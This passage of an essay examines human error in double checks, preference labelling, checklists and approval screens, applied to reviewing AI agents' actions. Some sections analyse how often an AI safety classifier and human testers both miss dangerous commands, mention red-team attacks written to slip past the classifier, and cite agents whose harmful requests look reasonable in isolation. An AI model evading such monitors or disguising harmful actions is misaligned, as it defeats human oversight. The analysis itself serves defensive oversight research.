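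The paper treats this result as disappointing, as its title indicates, but most of the remaining error comes from the very high starting rate. If a checker with the same error rate had erred independently, both people would have got 41.8 percent of the drug trials and 35.9 percent of the others wrong. The actual results are only a few points higher and imply dependence of about 14 and 15 percent, close to THERP's moderate level. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the check corrected every error that only one person made. Still, it suggests that if a task is hard enough, even a fairly independent second reader can leave many errors uncorrected.

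In plain copying, one person's error rate is already low, and it is clearer that two people's errors are not independent. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 0.29 percent for single data entry and 0.14 percent for double entry. If two typists each erred independently at the single-entry rate, both would err on less than 0.001 percent of fields. Some of the errors left after double entry probably arose outside the typing, where a second typist could not catch them.

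*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found one study, of 30 trials, that compared two people extracting data separately with one person extracting and another verifying. Separate extraction produced fewer errors but took 49 minutes longer on average. The review gives the difference in errors as 21.7 percent but calls it a risk difference in one place and a relative difference in another, so the size of the gain is unclear. The direction makes sense, since a verifier starts from an answer that may be wrong.

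### Nurses and a bank

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. A classic study cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double check and 2.98 with a single one. This is a 29 percent reduction, whereas independent checks would have removed nearly all errors. The researchers who ran the study doubted that the reduction mattered clinically.

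Later evidence is mixed. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review that found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. Across observational studies, nurses did between about half and nearly all of the required checks.

Even a completed check may add little. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Westbrook and colleagues in which only about 1 percent of double checks were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew the answer they were supposed to confirm, and primed checks brought no significant benefit. On the children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses used primed checks to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures. One nurse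 asked why they should repeat the whole process when the dose hadn't changed in three shifts. Dependence formulas don't distinguish a nurse who signs without looking from one who looks and misses the error, although these failures need different remedies.

In April 2024, an error at Citigroup also got past a formal second check. The bank meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but credited it with $81 trillion. According to Fortune (2025), a payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after it posted. *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that no money left the bank, and that Citigroup said other controls would have stopped it from leaving.

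One case can't show how often second checks fail. Lake adds that the bank had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion that year, but without the number of transactions checked, these don't give a rate either. The case does illustrate the value of checking different evidence. The third employee may have been no more careful than the other two, but the balances made the error hard to overlook. The equivalent for an AI agent's command would be to have one reviewer read the command and another look at the list of files it would delete.

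### More labels per pair, or more pairs

A company that can collect 9,000 labels can label 9,000 pairs once or 3,000 pairs three times. Labelling more pairs is usually better for training a reward model. With a slip rate of ε, a label carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean label, by the same reasoning that gave the number of extra labels needed for close pairs. At a slip rate of 2 percent, 9,000 single labels therefore carry as much information as about 8,300 clean ones. Majority votes on 3,000 pairs, each with an error rate of 0.12 percent, carry as much as about 2,990.

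By this measure, voting is always less efficient than labeling more pairs once each. A vote of three carries at most 2.25 times the information of a single label, even when annotators are barely better than chance, but costs three times as much. The calculation assumes that labels are the main cost and that the reward model can learn from similar pairs. If writing new prompts and generating responses is expensive, repeated labels make more sense.

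Repeated labelling is also worthwhile when individual labels have to be right, as in a test set or on a rare topic. In the earlier example of 500 unusual dangerous requests, taking the majority vote of three independent annotators would cut the expected number of wrong labels from 10 to 0.6. If the third annotator labels only the examples where the first two disagree, this requires about 520 extra labels, provided slips are the only source of disagreement. If annotators agreed only as often as the InstructGPT labellers did, more than a quarter of the examples would need a third label.

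Majority voting gives every annotator equal weight, which can make labels worse. Suppose one annotator errs on 1 percent of pairs and two others each err on 20 percent, all independently. The two weaker annotators can outvote the careful one, and the majority is wrong 4.3 percent of the time. Using only the careful annotator's labels would be more accurate.

The Dawid–Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each person is without an answer key:

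1. Start with the majority answer for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these, and estimate how often the annotator gives each wrong answer.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

With two options and the same error rate ε for both, an annotator's vote has weight ln((1 − ε)/ε). The careful annotator's vote has weight 4.6, and the other two have 1.4 each, or 2.8 together. If the careful annotator says A and the other two say B, the method gives A a probability of 86 percent. It can also estimate a separate error rate for each answer, which lets it detect an annotator who tends to click the right-hand option.

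The method adds little for slips alone. If everyone slips on about 1 percent of pairs, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to a majority vote. It also takes many labels to distinguish an annotator who slips 1 percent of the time from one who slips 2 percent of the time, since 100 labels contain only one or two slips. Most of the benefit comes from finding people who are careless or lack the knowledge for the task. Like voting, the method assumes that people err independently. If a confusing screen leads most annotators to the same wrong answer, the few who get it right look unreliable.

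### Voting away minority views

Both methods also assume that each pair has one right answer. Suppose 30 percent of annotators sincerely prefer the more cautious of two responses to a medical question. When each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the cautious response wins 30 percent of the time, and the reward model can learn that opinion is divided. A majority of three annotators picks it only 21.6 percent of the time, a majority of five picks it 16.3 percent of the time, and with enough annotators it almost never wins.

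Voting widens the reward gap, whereas slips narrow it. The true gap in this example is 0.85, but votes of three inflate it to 1.29 and votes of five to 1.64. A slip rate of 2 percent would have raised the cautious response's share only from 30 to 30.8 percent. On a divided question, using votes to remove slips therefore distorts the data about ten times as much as the slips did.

Dawid–Skene can make this worse. Annotators in the minority repeatedly disagree with the consensus, so the method estimates high error rates for them and discounts their other labels too, including those on questions of fact. The same can happen to the only annotator on a team who knows that two medicines are dangerous together.

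A company can avoid much of this by storing every label with its annotator's identifier and training on the individual labels, or on the share of votes for each response. A 2–1 split then counts as weaker evidence than a 3–0 split. Before discarding a minority label, the company can check for a slip by showing the annotator the pair again without revealing the other votes. Majority voting is safest on pairs with a clear factual answer, where a dissenting label is more likely to be an error.

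### People and AI curating data together

Because human labeling is expensive, some developers use a small number of careful human labels to guide a large number of AI labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million preference pairs, most of which already had labels from various sources.

In a first stage covering about a million pairs, human annotators verified some of the labels under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they remained responsible for the final answer. Language models labelled other pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their instructions, and several models voted to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to those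 the model got wrong, and repeated the process eight times.

No people took part in the later, larger stage. One automatic filter kept a pair only if its original label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified data and with either the language models or the best reward model so far. Curation kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the kept pairs averaged 85.8 percent on seven benchmarks, and adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised this to 88.6 percent. Many of the discarded labels must have been wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards. Few of these errors can have been human slips, because Liu and colleagues had put all the pairs with original human labels into the earlier stage.

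Experiments on one round of the process show where the improvement came from. Curation by language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved without them. Another experiment varied the help that human annotators received:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
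|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 3.2 points |

An attentive person who rereads a pair should catch most slips in its label, but rereading alone gained only 0.4 points. That is less than the largest difference, 0.6 points, that Liu and colleagues found between the three datasets before the experiment. Nearly all of the gain came from giving people information and tools, which help mainly with mistakes rather than slips. The language models in the study are now old, so the 0.1 for AI-only curation is probably too low for current models.

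### AI as the second reader

An AI model is well suited to catching an annotator's misclicks, because nothing about a pair of responses makes the model err just when the annotator clicks the wrong one. Misreadings are less clearly independent, since a long, confusing sentence may mislead both the model and the annotator.

A model disagrees with people for many reasons besides slips, so disagreement alone doesn't identify a slip. Suppose annotators slip on 1 percent of pairs and a model picks their intended answer 80 percent of the time. The model then disagrees with 206 of every 1,000 labels, and only 8 of those are slips. On obvious pairs, where the model picks the intended answer 99 percent of the time, it disagrees with about 20 labels, and half of them are slips. Rechecking disputed labels therefore finds far more slips per label checked on clear pairs than on close ones.

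Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI checker is valuable for catching harmful actions because its errors are only weakly related to a person's. A language model does not get tired on a night shift or stop noticing a hazard after months of routine. Radpour was responding to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers considered models unsafe partly because the models identified fewer than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour calculates that if a person misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI misses 30 percent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent.

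That multiplication assumes independence, and the figures are illustrative. They imply that the AI removes 70 percent of the person's misses. Radpour also cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors by 45 percent, from 22 to 12 percent, although the task and tool were different. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI uncritically, and calls this the most dangerous situation.

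Anthropic's test of its coding agent's permission prompts provides real counts. The company's automated classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. It alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, and the other two cells follow from the totals by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
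| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4 percent. Testers missed 86.4 percent overall and the classifier missed 11.0 percent, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed 0.864 × 0.110 = 9.5 percent, or about 100 commands. The excess of 10 is small but unlikely to be chance. The classifier missed 12.1 percent of the commands that testers approved and 4.2 percent of those they refused. A likely reason is that some commands looked more dangerous than others, so both the testers and the classifier were less likely to miss them.

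This supports Radpour less than it first appears to. The correlation between the two sets of errors is only 0.09, and adding the classifier to a human reviewer cuts the miss rate from 86.4 to 10.4 percent. But the correlation cannot be large when one reviewer misses nearly everything and the other misses little. Here it could not have exceeded 0.14, even if the testers had approved every command that the classifier missed. The joint miss rate would be 9.5 percent if the errors were independent and 11.0 percent if they overlapped completely. The actual rate of 10.4 percent is about three-fifths of the way to complete overlap.

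The overlap matters to a company that already has the classifier and is deciding whether to add a human reviewer. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding the testers raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. More attentive reviewers would add more, but the test can't show whether their errors would overlap with the classifier's to the same degree.

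Neither party saw the other's answer in this test. In ordinary use, someone who knows that a classifier has already passed a command may read it less carefully, which would increase the overlap. Attackers may increase it further by looking for commands that the classifier misses. Apollo Research, a safety company that Anthropic hired, wrote attacks for this purpose. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Nobody has published how many of the attacks it still misses a person would notice.

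The rule for combining the two answers can matter more than the overlap. If either the person or the classifier can block a command, 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test are blocked. If a person can overrule the classifier's blocks, and does so as readily as the testers approved commands, only the 137 commands (13 percent) that both would block are blocked. That is a worst case, since a warning would probably make people read more carefully.

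## Checklists, confirmation steps and interface design

A second reviewer catches an error after someone has made it. A company can also change the form, the prompt or the screen, so that people make fewer errors or notice their own in time. Each of these changes helps with some errors and does nothing for others:

| Measure | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A forgotten step | A step ticked but not done, and anything the list omits |
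| Confirmation step | Some wrong clicks | A misreading, because the person still believes it |
| Undo period | A wrong click that the person notices within seconds | Errors that nobody notices in time |
| Clearer display | Some misreadings | Wrong clicks |
| Reversible action | Any wrong approval that someone discovers before the backup expires | Leaked data, sent messages |

None of these measures teaches people what they don't know. A programmer who doesn't know that a script erases files will tick "I have read the command", confirm the approval and let the undo period run out. Only the measure in the last row helps in this case, because people can restore the files later even if nobody understood the command beforehand.

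### Surgical checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The study compared 3,733 patients treated before the list was introduced with 3,955 treated after. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

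It is hard to credit all of this to people forgetting fewer steps. The researchers tracked six of the steps, and some hospitals improved without doing them more consistently:

| Hospital | Patients who got all six steps | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 34.2% → 56.7% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Site 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| Site 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| Site 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |

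Site 5 improved on single steps, such as giving antibiotics at the right time, which rose from 30 to 96 percent of patients. Site 1 had no similar improvement, but its complications still fell by two-fifths. Haynes and colleagues suggest that team briefings, which were new to every hospital, may have helped, and that people may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being observed. The study had no control group, so it can't separate these causes.

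Many of the omissions came from hospital policy or routine rather than individual lapses. Only two of the eight hospitals had a policy of confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud. Three had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. With the checklist in use, staff still omitted at least one of the six steps for 43 percent of patients.

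A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014), found almost no benefit. It compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, with about 109,000 patients before and 106,000 after. It was the largest of the 13 studies reviewed in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. The results are compatible with deaths falling by up to about 20 percent, but not by nearly half, as they did at the eight hospitals.

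One possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. In the earlier study, the four hospitals in high-income countries also had no statistically significant fall in deaths (0.9 to 0.6 percent), although their complications fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent. Another possible explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and nearly all reported very high use. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that the checklist had probably failed there because teams had not really used it. The eight hospitals in the earlier study each had a local leader, training and a report on their own weak points. The two studies also counted complications differently, since the Ontario study relied on administrative records.

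None of the 13 studies in the review was a randomised trial, so the dispute is unresolved. I find the second explanation more useful for AI oversight because a reviewer can tick a box as easily as press "allow".

### Ticks without checks

THERP, the nuclear industry's original method, allows for this directly. The 1980 draft by Swain and Guttmann has one table for errors by people who use written procedures correctly and another for people who misuse or ignore them. The final handbook of 1983 gives these probabilities of skipping an item:

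| How people use the list | Up to 10 items | More than 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| They do each item, then tick it | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| The list has no boxes, or they tick wrongly | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| They don't use the list | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Using a list properly means reading one item, doing it and ticking it before reading the next. The handbook estimates a 0.5 probability that someone fails to do this. On a short list, the probability of skipping an item is 0.001 with proper use and 0.003 without it, so the average is 0.002. Tick boxes therefore cut omissions by a third, rather than the two-thirds that proper use would achieve. These are expert estimates, like most of THERP. Under the handbook's guidance, analysts should assume proper use for items where the person has to write down a reading. For example, a reviewer who could tick "backup checked" from memory would have to open the backup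 to enter its date.

Pilots have the same trouble with lists they know by heart. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit, killing 156 people, after the crew failed to run the checklist that would have shown the flaps were not set. NASA then began research on checklists. According to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), NASA found social reasons for their misuse as well as faults in their physical design. Much of this work drew on a field study that Degani and Wiener reported in *Cockpit Checklists*. They observed 42 crews in flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991).

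Pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had looked at a control in the wrong position, thought they saw it in the right one and given the usual checklist reply. Expectation caused these misreadings, and a checklist doesn't prevent them. Degani and Wiener also examined how pressure to depart on time affects checklist use, and annotators with quotas face similar pressure.

Software can stop people from skipping an item. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warned that systems that track skipped items may solve some problems and create others. If a labelling tool blocks incomplete forms, every box on a submitted form will be ticked, so a tick is weaker evidence that anyone did the check.

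### Labelling forms

The closest thing to a checklist in preference labelling is a form that replaces one overall choice with several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response is accurate and whether it follows the instructions. In the video study by Lian and colleagues, annotators agreed 77 percent of the time on such questions and 55 percent of the time on comparisons. Part of that gap arises because people who guess agree more often when there are fewer possible answers. The reported statistics imply that guessing alone would have produced agreement of about 55 percent on the yes-or-no questions and 30 percent on the comparisons. The gap is smaller after correcting for guessing, with annotators covering 49 percent of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement on the questions and 35 percent on the comparisons.

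Asking more questions leads to more slips, but each slip does less damage. Suppose an annotator answers five questions about each of two responses, A and B, and the tool prefers the response with more passes. A deserves five passes and B deserves four. With a slip rate of 0.3 percent per answer, the chance of at least one slip in ten answers is 3 percent. But a single slip can at worst produce a tie, and reversing the preference takes at least two. A reversal happens on about 0.01 percent of such pairs, compared with 0.3 percent when the annotator chooses between the responses with a single click. The calculation fails if the annotator mixes up the two responses and enters the answers for each under the other. A tool can make this less likely by showing the questions for one response at a time.

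A form also limits annotators to what its questions cover. Two answers about a medicine may both be accurate, complete and polite, while one leaves the crucial warning until its last paragraph. If no question covers where the warning appears, the form records a tie. Keeping an overall choice alongside the questions partly solves this and helps the tool catch slips. If answer A passes more questions but the annotator picks answer B, the tool can prompt them to check again. Sometimes the annotator will have had a good reason that the questions didn't cover.

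Requiring a written reason works similarly. If the annotator clicks B and writes "A has the right dose", a language model can flag the contradiction. There seems to be no measurement of how many slips this catches. If a pair takes a minute and the reason adds 30 seconds, the same budget buys a third fewer labels. At a slip rate of 0.3 percent, slips waste only about 1 percent of the budget, so requiring reasons everywhere would cost far more than it saved. Requiring them makes more sense for test sets and rare dangerous requests. Longer forms also reduce the number of labels a budget buys, so they are worth using only if they reduce mistakes and disagreement enough to make up for the loss.

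Three other features cost little time:

- **Randomised positions** stop a habit of clicking one side from favouring one model. Swapping the sides between pairs also causes some slips, so the tool should mark the two responses clearly and show the chosen one again before storing the label.
- **A tie button** spares annotators a coin toss on close pairs. If it sits between the other two buttons, a click that lands one button off produces a tie instead of a reversed preference. But Lian and colleagues point out that it is difficult to define how similar two responses must be to count as tied, and a tie is also a convenient answer for someone who hasn't read them.
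- **A way to revise** the last label lets people fix the slips they notice. If annotators noticed as many as the Korean operators working alone did, a back button would fix about a fifth of their wrong clicks.

### Redesigned approval screens

SPAR-H's multipliers suggest that fixing a poor interface reduces errors far more than improving an adequate one. In the worksheets that Kelly and Boring teach from, a poor interface raises the error probability tenfold compared with an adequate one, while a good interface only halves it.

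Two experiments from 2026 tested new screens for reviewing agents. One, published in February in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In an initial study, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised it on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

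After trying several designs, the researchers built a screen that lists the task's requirements, each with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, along with the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item opens the supporting evidence. Another 12 employees then judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using the old screen for four tasks and the new one for four others. Half of the answers were wrong.

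| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to 2 judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, so the new screen reduced false alarms by two but did not help participants catch more errors. With the old screen, they were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new screen they were about equally sure of both and so had less reason to look again.

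Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled participants. The screen relied on the agent's own account, so it ticked a requirement even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The sample was small, and participants had five minutes and a browser, so they could redo much of a task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the screens.

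In the November experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent whose harmful actions looked reasonable in isolation. They made 960 decisions, 240 on each of four screens. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the full log, but it quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps just above the buttons. One such statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

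| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 57% |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 68% |
| Details, instructions and full log | 39 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 77% |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 29 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 82% |

After adjustment, the fourth screen's advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the same number with each screen.

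The extra refusals matter more when harmful requests are rarer than in the experiment, where they made up half of the total. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates applied, moving from the short description to the fourth screen would stop one more harmful action for about every 190 extra refusals of legitimate requests. The median decision also took 33 seconds on the fourth screen, compared with 16 on the simplest, which adds almost an hour over 200 prompts a day. A screen like this is therefore better kept for the few requests that could do serious harm.

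The fourth screen also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test with 120 violations, that software detected 107, missed 7 and reported missing evidence for 6. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, much as a false green tick does, but they did not test this.

### Confirmations, delays and undo

The most common safeguard against a wrong click is a second question, such as "Are you sure?" In theory, it stops almost all wrong clicks. Korean crews carried out a wrong action on simple controls 0.11 percent of the time. If a reviewer pressed the wrong key that often, independently at both questions, a wrong approval would get through about once in 800,000 attempts.

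The answer to "Are you sure?" is nearly always yes, so people soon press Enter twice out of habit, and the second press no longer depends on what the screen shows. If a reviewer answers nine confirmations in ten this way, the rate of wrong approvals falls only from 0.11 to about 0.10 percent. Hossain and colleagues cite field research showing that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar ones. People also refuse permission prompts less often as a session goes on, which fits the same pattern.

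Even an attentive person usually confirms what they meant to do rather than what the command will do. Someone who has misread "production" as "staging" will confirm the deletion because they are sure they want to delete the staging database. A confirmation step can catch that error only if it presents the information differently, for instance by showing how many customer records the command would delete. Asking the person to type the database's name is a stronger check, because the typing can't become a habit when the name keeps changing.

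Confirmations also take a lot of time if they appear everywhere. For the programmer with 50,000 prompts a year, of which 50 are dangerous, two extra seconds per prompt add up to 28 hours a year. The extra question could prevent at most about one dangerous action in 18 years, because that is how often a wrong key press would let one through. Asking it only for the riskiest 2 percent of prompts would cut the time to about half an hour a year, and people would see it too rarely to answer by reflex.

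A programmer who is typing when a prompt appears may hit Enter before seeing it. Disabling the buttons for the first second or so makes that key press harmless. Longer delays are harder to justify. Five seconds on each of 200 prompts adds up to 17 minutes a day, and nothing makes people spend that time reading. Forcing people to answer more slowly was one of the remedies that failed in the research on rare targets.

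Delaying the action after approval works better for wrong clicks. The screen can show a message that a named folder will be deleted in ten seconds, with a button to stop it. This gives people the feedback they need to notice a slip, and they don't have to do anything if the approval was right. The Korean operators who noticed an error began correcting it within a couple of seconds, so ten seconds is probably enough. Reviewers may also catch more than the fifth of errors that operators working alone corrected, because the message tells them which folder is about to be deleted.

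Making the action reversible protects against far more mistakes. If "delete" moves files to a folder that the system keeps for 30 days, the programmer can recover from a wrong key press, a misread path or a script whose effect nobody understood. Even if the approval was automatic, the files can be restored as long as someone notices within the 30 days that they are gone. The folder takes up storage, and an agent might empty it too, so the backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it.

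Sending data outside the company can't be undone. An email to the wrong person or a published password can cause harm within minutes, and a ten-second window to cancel may pass before anyone has reread the address. The software can hold messages going outside the company as drafts until the user has finished the current task and can read them without interruption, but this delays urgent messages too.
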